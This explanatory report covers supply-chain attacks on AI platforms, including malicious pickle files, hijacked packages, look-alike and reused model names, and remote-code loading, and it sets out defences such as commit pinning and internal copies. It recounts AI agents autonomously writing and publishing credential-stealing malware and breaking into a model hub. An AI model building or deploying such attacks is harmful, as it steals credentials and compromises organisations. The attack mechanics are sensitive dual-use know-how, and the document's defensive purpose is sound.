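# Supply-chain attacks on AI platforms through models, tools, packages and containers

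## What an AI platform takes in from others and how it is attacked

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component that the victim chose to install or run. In the best-known case, in 2020, intruders hid a Trojan horse in the software updates of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management tools. Customers installed the updates as usual, which gave the intruders a way into thousands of companies and the US government.

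An AI platform, meaning the machines and software on which an organisation runs AI models, is open to the same kind of attack. Like nearly every computer system, it takes in software libraries, but it also takes in trained models, datasets and tools for AI agents. Strangers make most of these components and publish them on open sites. A model hub is a public site where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. The largest is Hugging Face, with more than three million model repositories. A package registry is a public index from which installers fetch software libraries. PyPI, the registry for Python, matters most here because developers write most AI software in Python.

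### An example platform

As an example, an imaginary insurance company builds a chatbot for its claims staff. An employee's question goes first to a gateway, a server that passes requests to many model providers and stores the keys for them. A key is a secret string that a provider uses to identify who is calling and whom to bill. The gateway sends hard questions to commercial providers and routine ones to an open model on the insurer's own hardware.

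The chatbot also has two agent tools. The first is an MCP server that looks up claims in the company database. An MCP server is a program that provides tools to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The second is a skill for writing letters to customers. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can install.

The open model runs inside a container, on a graphics processor (GPU). A container is a process that the operating system keeps apart from others on the same machine, called the host. All of these processes share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Each container starts from an image, a package of all the files the program needs.

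The insurer's own programmers wrote a few hundred lines of code. The rest came from outside.

| Component | Who made it | What it can reach once it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | A lab trained the base model, a second team adapted it, a volunteer repackaged the files | Every conversation it answers and, through its output, both tools; the whole container, if the file carries code that runs on loading |
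| Model server (the program that loads the model and answers requests) | An open-source project with many contributors | The model, the employees' questions, the GPU, the container's network connection |
| Gateway | A start-up, plus the authors of all the Python packages it depends on | The keys for every provider and the text of every request |
| MCP server | A single developer | The claims database, with whatever rights the insurer gave it |
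| Skill | A pseudonymous account on a public skill registry | Whatever the agent can reach |
| Container image | A chip maker, a Linux distribution and whoever added the last layer | Attached folders and devices; the host as well, if an attacker finds a way out of the container |

A model has several parts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Hugging Face model as a repository that contains configuration, weights (the numbers that training produces) and code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists two more parts that are easy to overlook. An adapter, a small add-on set of weights, can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model processes, can alter how a dangerous string is split. Several parties have often handled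 the files, because training, adaptation and use in an application usually fall to different teams and sometimes to different companies, as Google (2025) notes in announcing a library for signing models.

A component's access depends on the rights it runs with and has little to do with its purpose. Python doesn't isolate the packages in a program from one another, so a small date-formatting library inside the gateway can read the provider keys from memory. Skills are a greater risk because agents tend to have broad access. A malicious skill gets whatever access the agent has, which in a company can include databases, internal networks and cloud credentials, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026).

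### Malicious, hijacked and flawed components

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), separates attacks, in which someone alters software before delivery, from vulnerabilities, which are often unintended flaws that people notice only after the software has shipped. Anyone responding to an incident needs a finer division, because a publisher who was dishonest all along calls for a different remedy than an honest publisher who lost control of an account. It therefore helps to distinguish three ways in: dishonest publishers, hijacked accounts and vulnerabilities.

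A malicious component is one that its publisher made to do damage. The publisher offers it under an attractive name, often one that resembles a well-known organisation's. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub found five such models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Because no safe version exists, the platform's operators have to remove the component and treat everything it could reach as exposed.

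In a hijacking, an attacker publishes a harmful version of an honest publisher's component under its genuine name. To do this, the attacker steals a maintainer's password or access token, or breaks into the release pipeline (the automated system that builds, signs and publishes the software). *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used stolen login tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Earlier releases of a hijacked component are usually sound, so investigators need to establish exactly which version each machine installed, and when.

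A flawed component contains an accidental error and works normally until an attacker sends input that triggers it. Log4Shell, which came to light in 2021, was such a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs. Typing a short text into a web form could be enough to run code on someone else's server. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that some programs contained Log4j as many as twelve layers deep in their components, and many of those layers had to be updated before the fix could reach the top. AI projects inherit flaws in the same way. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research in which language-model repositories frequently depended on packages with known vulnerabilities.

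Some cases are hard to classify. A model that uses a famous lab's name counts as malicious rather than hijacked, because the attacker hasn't compromised the lab's account. If the gateway's maker publishes a release that includes a hijacked library, only the library counts as hijacked.

The sorting matters because the remedies conflict. A team that installs every update within an hour closes flaws quickly but runs the greatest risk of installing a hijacked release before anyone has noticed. The Next Web describes two hijacks in spring 2026 that lasted 90 and 42 minutes. A team that waited a few days to update would have avoided both, but during those days it would have been exposed to any flaw that the latest release had fixed.

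### Why attackers choose AI platforms

The insurer's gateway holds the keys for every model provider the insurer pays, and the machine it runs on may well store cloud and database credentials too, so a single theft yields all of them. The Next Web reported that an earlier hijack of LiteLLM, in March 2026, may have exposed 500,000 credentials, including keys for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Attackers also steal computing power. Thirty skills from a single author secretly used other people's agents to mine cryptocurrency.

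Attacks are also easy to hide in model files, because the files are large and hard to inspect. The repository for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, takes up about 30 gigabytes, and the one for the largest model in that family takes up about 2.3 terabytes. An expert can work out what an ordinary program does even without the source code, but Chaudhuri and colleagues write that people can only watch how a model responds to a small fraction of all possible inputs. Someone could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and a buyer's tests would probably never include the phrase.

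The security company Semgrep says in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Because there is also no reliable way to check, according to Semgrep, the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

Some model formats can also run code. To load a model, a program must turn a stored file back into objects in memory, which programmers call deserialization. In pickle, Python's format for storing objects, the file is a series of instructions for rebuilding them, and its author can include an instruction that runs any code they choose. The code runs during loading, before anyone queries the model. Safer formats exist, such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of them. This removes the danger of code running during loading, but the weights are still unreadable.

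Attackers also target hubs themselves, since so many platforms download from them. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* that Hugging Face confirmed an intrusion by an AI agent in July 2026.

### CVE, CVSS and the KEV catalog

Security teams track known software vulnerabilities using public identifiers called CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Each CVE identifies one vulnerability; for example, Log4Shell is CVE-2021-44228. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, authorises software makers, researchers and national response teams to assign the identifiers and publish a short record for each.

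The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or more counts as critical, and Log4Shell has a 10. Advisories usually print the base score, which reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. A medium-scoring flaw in the KEV catalog often deserves attention before a critical one that nobody has exploited, especially if the component faces the internet.

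All of this works well for flawed components but badly for malicious ones. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Code written to do harm has no such weakness, and the CVE Program forbids its numbering authorities to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. They may choose whether to assign a CVE number when an attacker has turned a genuine product malicious. The backdoor that an attacker planted in XZ Utils, a Linux compression tool, received one in 2024 (CVE-2024-3094), but many hijacked packages never do.

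A missing CVE therefore does not mean that a component is safe. Suppose the insurer's letter-writing skill also copies customer files to a stranger's server. It will normally have no CVE or CVSS score, so a scanner that compares installed versions with CVE records will not flag it. Nor will it appear in the KEV catalog, because CISA lists only flaws that have a CVE. Even a component with no malicious code can be risky without having a CVE, since a numbering authority may decline to assign one to a dangerous default setting that is well documented and widely known.

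### What sets models apart from ordinary software

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, argue that open models carry serious supply-chain risks, that attackers already exploit some of them, and that the defences are mostly missing. They compare producing a model to producing software. Training code corresponds to source code, training data to the libraries it depends on, training to the build (the step that turns source code into a finished product), and the trained model to the package. The slides for their conference talk mark eight points along this chain where an attacker can step in, from an unauthorised change to the training code to a takeover of the hub. Machine-learning researchers have studied one of the eight, compromised training data, at length. The paper describes real or plausible attacks at the others.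 Its examples include an intern whom ByteDance reportedly dismissed for interfering with a training run, and 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens that researchers found.

A model is harder for users to check than open-source software. It comes with a model card, in which the publisher describes its purpose, limits and sometimes its training data, but the publisher can lie on the card. Someone who doubts an open-source program can read the source, build the program again and compare the results. This is seldom possible for a large model, because publishers often keep the training data private and, as of 2025, no cryptographic method for proving how a model was made could handle large ones. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that datasets change without a new version number and that training often involves improvised steps that nobody records in one place. Models are also harder to repair, since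 a programmer who finds a bad library can rebuild in minutes, while a lab that finds bad training data may face another long and expensive training run.

Signing practices also differ between registries. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, accepts only packages with a cryptographic signature. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, but fewer than 2% of its models used this option in the studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. They propose that publishers sign models through Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an identity such as an email account and records it in a public log. Users can then confirm that a download matches what the publisher released, and publishers who watch the log can spot releases that someone else made in their name.

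Meiklejohn and colleagues consider three objections to their position: other problems with open models may be more urgent, the tools may still be changing too fast, and any workable protection may add too much overhead. Their measurements largely answer the last objection, since hashing and signing a 2.3-terabyte model took about 32 minutes on a large server. The objection about changing tools has some force, and they respond by proposing to build signing into the hubs, which change less than the frameworks do. How urgent signing is depends on which attacks an operator fears most. Signatures help against hijacked models, but not against a flaw in the model server or a malicious model that its creator has signed.

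## Choosing a model on a public hub and fixing its version

The insurer identifies its open model in a configuration file by a short name, such as openai/privacy-filter. The part before the slash is the account that published the model, and the part after it is the model's name. A download request can add a revision, which selects one version of the files.

When software requests a model, Hugging Face looks up the account and the model, following a redirect if the model has moved to another account. It then finds the commit (a saved state of the whole repository) that the requested revision refers to, and sends the files from that commit. If the request doesn't specify a revision, the software downloads the latest version on the main branch, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*.

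Any part of the request can mislead. The account name may belong to someone different today than it did last year. The model name doesn't identify the publisher, because any account can use it. The revision can be a branch, tag, pull request or commit hash, and only a commit hash always refers to the same files. A branch such as main points to a new commit every time the publisher saves a change, and publishers can move tags too. A pull request is a proposed change, often from someone outside the account, so requesting one can fetch a stranger's files from a trusted lab's repository.

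Publishers often change a model's files after upload. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found changes to the weight files in about a third of the models it examined. Most such changes are presumably honest corrections, but the publisher of the malicious Mir2k models also changed those models after uploading them.

### Look-alike names

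Anyone can register an unclaimed account name, even one that closely resembles a famous one. This is called typosquatting, and *TypoSmart* (2025), which presents a system for detecting it, traces the practice to permissive naming rules. To imitate google-bert/bert-base-uncased, a well-known Google language model, an attacker could register an account name with each g replaced by a q and keep the model name unchanged. A PyPI package name has only one part, so an imitator has to alter it. On Hugging Face, an imitator can copy the model name exactly, and people who read only the part after the slash won't notice.

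In 2025 a team from two Chinese universities compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded ones and counted 1,574 "potentially malicious" look-alikes. The team considered only 10.4% of these, or roughly 160 models, to have suspicious and harmful characteristics, which the abstract does not define. A similar name is weak evidence of harm, because people who adapt or repackage a model usually keep part of its name. The team also examined 127,011 organisation accounts and found 302 with look-alike names, of which 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent.

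A comparison with the 100 most downloaded models will also miss imitations of a model that came out last week. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) argues that typosquatting is a greater risk for models than for ordinary packages because every new state-of-the-art model creates a new opportunity for it. Language models also sometimes invent repository names, and *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes how an attacker could register a name that several models tend to invent.

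Hugging Face lets an organisation verify its account by showing that it controls a web domain. The resulting badge helps expose imitators, but it is not a check on the quality of the files. A missing badge is weak evidence of an imitator, since only 199 of the 6,243 organisations in the 2023 study had one. Following the link to the model from the lab's own website is more dependable.

### The fake OpenAI model

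In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks a copy appeared under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the security company found malicious code in the copy on 7 May. A teaser for this report in HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) gives the year as 2025, which must be a mistake because the genuine model was not released until April 2026, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported.

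The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to the genuine documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. It failed silently on Linux and macOS. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it.

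The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Its evidence about the likes is strong. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names consisting of a first name, a surname and three digits, and another 153 had names consisting of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an account called anthfu, which on 24 April had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical malicious script.

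The case against relying on the download count is more indirect, but Hugging Face's counting method makes inflation plausible. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small configuration file. It counts even HEAD requests, which fetch a file's details but not its contents. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the figures also include repeat downloads by the same user, so one automated program can account for thousands of downloads.

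The download count can't support the claim in TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers. Even a genuine download did no harm unless someone also ran the script on Windows.

### Popularity as evidence

Genuine download counts are also poor evidence of safety, because a model's users may all have assumed that someone else had checked it. The model lxyuan/distilbert-student has more than 655,000 downloads, although security scanners have flagged it as able to run code when it is loaded. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* traced 16,977 flagged models and found 3,757 of them named in public code, across 5,040 GitHub repositories. A flag isn't proof of an attack, and the most frequently named model was a test file from Hugging Face itself. But the study also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python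 files that used flagged models, and none of those patterns included a check of where a model came from.

A repository's download count may also have built up under a previous owner. According to Hugging Face's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *Tools Availability For The Step 3.7 Flash Model*, the count carries over when the owner transfers the repository to another account.

### Abandoned account names

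A correctly spelled name can also lead to the wrong files. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, a stranger can register the account name and recreate the models under their old names. Unit 42 calls this Model Namespace Reuse and describes two versions of it.

In the simpler version, the owner deletes the account and its models together. Downloads then fail with a "not found" error (404), so users at least have a chance to notice. If a stranger later takes over the account name, downloads work again but deliver the stranger's files.

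In the other version, the owner transfers the models to a new account before deleting the old one, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name (status code 307), so those requests still succeed. Once a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model with the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model without any interruption or error.

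Unit 42 tested the method on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face, and a green tick marks the models that Google has verified can be deployed. Unit 42 found several models with the tick whose authors had deleted their accounts. It registered one of the account names and uploaded a model under the original model's name, with hidden code that gave its researchers remote access. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained entry to the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The method also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the customer's model endpoint, which gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. Unit 42 removed its hidden code after each test.

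Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment, which leaves a gap of up to a day. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but reports no comparable change at either company. It also found reusable names on Google's data-science site Kaggle and in thousands of open-source projects.

The security company Legit Security had earlier shown the same weakness with renamed accounts. It took over sberbank-ai, the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. According to The Information, Hugging Face replied that it automatically retires the old names of its most popular models, but the system had missed this one, and staff then blocked the name by hand. GitHub, the code-hosting site, publishes its threshold for retiring names. For example, nobody can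 reuse an old combination of account and repository name if other people copied the repository more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed the account.

*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found a similar problem with web addresses. Hugging Face hosts small AI apps that other websites embed in their pages, and an attacker could claim a deleted app's address and make those sites display malicious content. These findings come from researchers' own tests. Neither Unit 42 nor Legit Security reports a criminal using an abandoned model name.

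### Pinning a commit and keeping an internal copy

Pinning a component means fixing it to one exact version. To pin a model on Hugging Face, a user puts the commit hash in the revision field. The hash is a 40-character string that Git, the version-control system behind the repositories, computes from the files and their history. If anyone changes a file, the new commit gets a different hash. Hugging Face requires the full hash and doesn't accept the seven-character short form programmers often use.

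A pinned hash protects the insurer from later changes to the main branch and from reused names. A stranger who takes over the account starts a repository with a different history, so the hub can't find the requested commit and the download fails. If the stranger uploads the original history again, the hash leads to the original files.

A failed download may still stop the chatbot from starting, and a pinned request relies on Hugging Face to send the right files. Unit 42 therefore recommends that organisations keep their own copies of models for sensitive or production systems, and make each copy only after scanning and checking the files. The insurer could do this as follows:

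1. Find the model through the lab's own website, and check that the name doesn't redirect to another account.
2. Choose a commit from the main branch's history and record its full hash, along with the date and the reason for choosing the model.
3. Download that commit to a separate machine that holds no credentials. The download tool can leave out file types that the insurer doesn't need.
4. Inspect the files, record a hash of each one, and copy them to internal storage that the model servers can read but not change.
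5. Point the model servers at the internal copy and block their access to the hub.
6. Search the company's code for other model names. Unit 42 found reusable names in default settings, example notebooks and documentation.

The last step matters because a pin covers only one repository. If the insurer uses an adapter from one account with a base model from another, it has to pin both.

| Event | Download by name only | Pinned commit | Internal copy |
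|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher, or someone who has stolen the account, changes the files | New files arrive | Old files arrive | Old files stay in use |
| A stranger takes over an abandoned name | The stranger's files arrive | Download fails | Old files stay in use |
| The publisher deletes the model | Download fails | Download fails | Old files stay in use |
| The files were already malicious when the team chose them | Harm | Harm | Harm |
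| The publisher corrects a flaw | The correction arrives | The flaw remains | The flaw remains |

Neither measure helps if the files were bad from the start. If the insurer had pinned Open-OSS/privacy-filter on 7 May, it would have received the same malicious script every time. The script fetched the harmful command from another site, so the attacker could replace the command without changing the commit hash. An internal copy would have contained the same script, although a server without internet access could not have fetched the command. A hash also doesn't show who made the files, which is what signatures are for.

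If an attacker has already taken over a model's account, pinning the newest commit can keep the malicious version in use even after the hub restores the original. A team that starts pinning models it already uses should therefore first compare the current files with an older copy. Hugging Face's download software often leaves one behind, because it stores downloads in folders named after their commit hash.

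Since corrections no longer arrive automatically, somebody at the insurer has to look for them. A new version should go through the same steps as a new model, and the team should keep the old copy until the replacement has worked in production for a while.

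## Loading a model file without running its author's code

After the insurer chooses a model and copies its files, the model server has to load them. An attacker has four main ways to run code at this stage. A pickle file can call functions while Python rebuilds the model. A malformed file can exploit a memory error in the program that reads it. The repository can include Python files, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. A configuration file can list functions for the loading software to call.

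### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle can save almost any Python object, which makes it convenient for models. Liu, Meng and colleagues write in *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) that pickle became the industry standard after PyTorch, a leading library for building and running neural networks, adopted it in 2018 for saving models.

Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the instructions used in pickle files include one that calls a function. Python carries out a file's instructions in order and keeps intermediate values on a stack, a pile that instructions add items to or take items from.

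Take a simplified file that stores the date 5 December 2026. Loading it goes like this:

1. Two instructions put the words "datetime" and "date" on the stack.
2. The next instruction replaces the two words with the thing they refer to. Python imports its datetime module, if the program hasn't already done so, and looks up "date" inside it.
3. Further instructions put the numbers 2026, 12 and 5 on the stack and bundle them together.
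4. An instruction called REDUCE takes "date" and the bundle off the stack, calls "date" with the three numbers, and puts the resulting date object on the stack.
5. A STOP instruction ends the process, and Python returns the date to the program that asked for it.

Python doesn't check in step 2 whether the words refer to something that makes dates, or to anything a model would need. If the file contains the name of Python's print function and the word "hello", loading it prints "hello". If it contains the name of a function that passes commands to the operating system, loading it runs whatever command the author put in the bundle. Python's official *pickle* documentation warns that the format "is not secure" and tells users to load only data they trust.

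The file holds only the name of each function and its module, so the function's code must already be on the victim's machine. An attacker can therefore do harm with a very short file that calls ordinary functions from Python or common libraries. Blocking the obviously dangerous functions doesn't solve the problem, because many others call them indirectly. Liu and colleagues found 133 functions that an attacker could use this way, and the scanners they tested missed nearly all of them.

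The victim may also get a working model. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, saved it with pickle, and added a few instructions before the original ones. Loading the altered file listed the contents of the current folder, a harmless stand-in for an attack, and then ran the original instructions for rebuilding the network.

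Real attackers don't always take that trouble. In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* described models on the hub that ran code when loaded. In March 2026 a security researcher found one that was presented as a Qwen2 language model but contained no weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that the repository held a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The hub had counted 108 downloads in three days. The file size alone should have shown that the model was fake, since real language models take up at least hundreds of megabytes.

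Pickle data is often hard to recognise from the outside. Files ending in .bin, .pt, .pth or .ckpt frequently contain it, sometimes inside a compressed archive. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways that loading a model can lead to loading pickle data across five libraries: PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras, NumPy, Joblib and NVIDIA's NeMo. A model file can also arrive inside a software package. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* describes two Python packages, named to imitate Alibaba's cloud service, that loaded a PyTorch file called model.pt. Hidden code in the file collected information about the machine and sent it away. The user could not choose how the file was loaded, because the package's author had also written the loading code.

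### What each format can execute

Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving instructions out of the file. A safetensors file begins with a number that gives the length of its header. The header is written in JSON, a plain text format for structured data, and lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights. A program that reads the file copies numbers into memory and does not need to call any function the author chose.

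The drawback is that the file can't describe the model's architecture, meaning how the layers connect and what each one computes. The loading software must get that elsewhere, usually from its own library of known architectures.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model's architecture and weights together. Its Lambda layer lets a model file include any function the model's author writes. Newer versions have a safe mode, on by default, that blocks loading these functions from the file. Casey and colleagues point out that an attacker can still supply a loading script that contains the function, but the victim then has to run the attacker's script, as with the fake OpenAI model.

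ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, stores a graph of standard operations such as multiplying two matrices. Casey and colleagues class it as unsafe, which seems too harsh. Their attack hides code in the model's metadata, and the code runs only if the victim, or a script from the attacker, extracts and executes it. Almost any file could carry code this way. A more realistic danger comes from models that need custom operations, because to run them the user has to install a separate library of ordinary program code.

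| Format | What the file contains | What can run during loading |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, loaded without restrictions | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Any function that Python can import on the machine |
| Pickle, loaded by PyTorch with weights_only=True | The same instructions | Functions on an approved list, or any code if the loader has a flaw |
| Safetensors | Weights and a description of them | Nothing, unless the program that reads the file has a flaw |
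| Keras | Architecture, weights and sometimes the author's own functions | The author's functions if safe mode is off, or any code if safe mode has a flaw |
| ONNX | A graph of standard operations, weights and metadata | Nothing from the author, unless the user adds a library of custom operations or the reader has a flaw |

### PyTorch's restricted loading

Many older models exist only as pickle files, so PyTorch offers a restricted way to load them. When a programmer calls torch.load with weights_only=True, PyTorch looks up each name in the file (step 2 in the date example) on a list of approved functions and types, and stops loading if the name isn't there. The list covers what a file of weights normally needs. This setting has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

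The default doesn't help if the program overrides it. Programmers sometimes write weights_only=False to get an old file to load, and the setting still applies after an upgrade. The insurer should search for weights_only=False in its own code and in any example code it has copied.

For years PyTorch's documentation presented the restricted setting, weights_only=True, as safe. The security researcher Ji'an Zhou then showed that a malicious file could run commands even with the setting on, according to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. Zhou noted that people had turned it on precisely to avoid this danger. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, dates the announcement to 18 April 2025 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier versions as affected and 2.6.0 as the fix. A team that loaded strangers' files with an affected version can't assume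 that no code ran just because the setting was on.

Version 2.6.0 is no longer enough either, because in January 2026 PyTorch's developers disclosed another flaw in the restricted loader, CVE-2026-24747, which they fixed in version 2.10.0. MITRE's official record, *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8. A user has to load the malicious file, but the attacker needs no account or other access.

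Sources disagree about how close this flaw is to use in real attacks. The security company Positive Technologies describes it as "fully weaponized" in its entry *Facebook · Pytorch · CVE-2026-24747*. CISA's assessment in the official record lists no exploitation, but it dates from 30 January 2026, three days after publication, so it doesn't cover what happened later. An upgrade is available, and installing it is the practical answer in either case for someone who loads strangers' files.

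The upgrade has to reach every copy of PyTorch. A company may have one version on its programmers' laptops and another inside each container image that serves a model. Red Hat's part of the MITRE record, for example, lists a corrected build of an OpenShift AI container image that runs vLLM, a popular model server. Updating PyTorch on the host would not have fixed a container started from the old image.

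### Memory errors in file readers

CVE-2026-24747 works differently from an ordinary pickle attack. A parser is the code that works out a file's structure, and parsers written in languages such as C++ often manage memory directly. If a file declares a block of a thousand numbers but the block contains two thousand, a parser that doesn't check for the mismatch may reserve room for a thousand and then copy all of them. The extra numbers overwrite whatever is next in memory. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who arranges the extra numbers carefully can sometimes take control of it.

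According to Positive Technologies, PyTorch's restricted loader did not check that the declared size of stored data matched its real size, or that instructions for adding entries to a dictionary (Python's structure for pairing names with values) were applied to a dictionary. A file that violated either condition could corrupt memory. The list of approved functions doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to call a function outside the list.

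Memory errors can occur in the reader of any format, including safetensors, ONNX and GGUF (a single-file format for running language models locally), but a simple format leaves less room for them. A safetensors reader has to check a short header and a set of positions, while PyTorch's restricted loader has to carry out many different instructions safely. A data-only format therefore lowers this risk as well, but a platform still needs updates to fix the remaining flaws and isolation to limit the damage from flaws that nobody has reported yet.

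### Python files shipped with the model

A safetensors file can't describe a model's architecture, so somebody has to supply the code for it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, contains code for hundreds of common architectures. When a lab invents a new one, it can put its own Python files in the model repository. The auto_map entry in the repository's config.json specifies which Python file the library should use for each part of the model.

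The library runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to True. They then run with the loading program's permissions before the library reads any weights, so storing all the weights in safetensors gives no protection against them. Model cards for new architectures often include instructions to turn the option on, and model servers such as vLLM have a similar switch in their start-up settings, so a team may have enabled it for one model and forgotten about it.

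In November 2026 an AI agent used this method to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts the findings, which JFrog published on 24 November. That same day, a new account uploaded a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The name suggested an adapted version of a small Meta model, but the repository contained a credential stealer and no real weights.

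The attacker had provided several ways for the malicious program to start. The auto_map entry pointed to malicious Python files, which would run for anyone who had turned on trust_remote_code. Two pickle files ending in .bin contained the same code. The chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, contained another attempt to start the malicious program. Someone who refused remote code but loaded the .bin files without restrictions would still have run the malicious code.

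Once running, the program collected environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. Operators often store passwords and API keys in them. The program also looked for the token that identifies a container to Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. It then uploaded everything it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using an access token stored in the malicious files. The upload would look like normal traffic to a network administrator, because model servers routinely connect to model hubs.

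The program's first victim was the attacker's own machine, on which it had been built. It ran there fourteen seconds after the upload and published the machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the attack came from ARTEX, an agent built for offensive hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The leaked data also showed that the agent was operating a phishing server. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

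About five hours later the account, now under a different name, published mistral-7b-utterance. This model had no weight files, so Hugging Face had no pickle to flag and displayed no warning. Its code searched for folders and database settings that seem to belong to one model-serving platform, which suggests that the attacker had a target in mind. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data in the places where stolen data would have arrived, so there is no known victim besides the agent.

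The agent wrote the malware, published it, tested it and produced a second version within hours, which shows how little effort such attacks now take. The case provides little evidence of how often they succeed. ThreatRoundup recommends PyTorch 2.6 or later as protection against the pickle files. Version 2.6 blocks them, but it is a poor choice now because it has a flaw that was fixed in 2.10.0.

For the insurer, the simplest rule is to leave trust_remote_code off. If a model won't load without it, a newer release of the Transformers library may already contain the architecture. If not, a programmer should read the model's Python files, which is feasible because they usually run to hundreds or a few thousand lines. The insurer should then pin the commit that the programmer read. An auto_map entry can also point to code in a different repository, and that code needs its own pin.

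Keeping credentials off the machine that loads the model would also have limited this attack, because the machine would have held little worth stealing. ThreatRoundup recommends a network rule that lets servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it, which would have stopped the upload. A server that works only from an internal copy, as in the procedure for the insurer, needs no connection to Hugging Face at all.

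### Configuration files that name functions

Python's documentation says that reading untrusted JSON does not, in itself, let an attacker run code. But even a plain-text configuration file can be dangerous if a program takes a name from it, looks up the function with that name and calls it. The same kind of lookup makes pickle dangerous. The user doesn't have to permit remote code, because the function is already on the machine.

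Keras had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-1550. A .keras file is an archive that includes a config.json file, which describes each layer and names the Python class that builds it and the module where Keras can find that class. An attacker could replace these names with those of unrelated functions and add arguments. Keras then called the functions while loading the model, even in safe mode. The flaw affected Keras 3 before version 3.9.0, which limited what a configuration could refer to. Researchers soon got around the limits by using functions that still passed the check. This second flaw, CVE-2025-8747, affected versions up to 3.10.0, and Keras fixed it in 3.11.0.

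Datasets can have configuration files too. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the agent exploited two flaws in the company's loader for dataset configurations to read files and then run code, according to HiddenLayer.

Safe mode in Keras and weights_only in PyTorch were both added to formats that can call functions, to restrict which ones a file may use. Researchers have found gaps in each check more than once. The checks are worth having because they stop simple attacks, but they aren't as safe as a format that has no function calls.

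### Pickle data sent over a network

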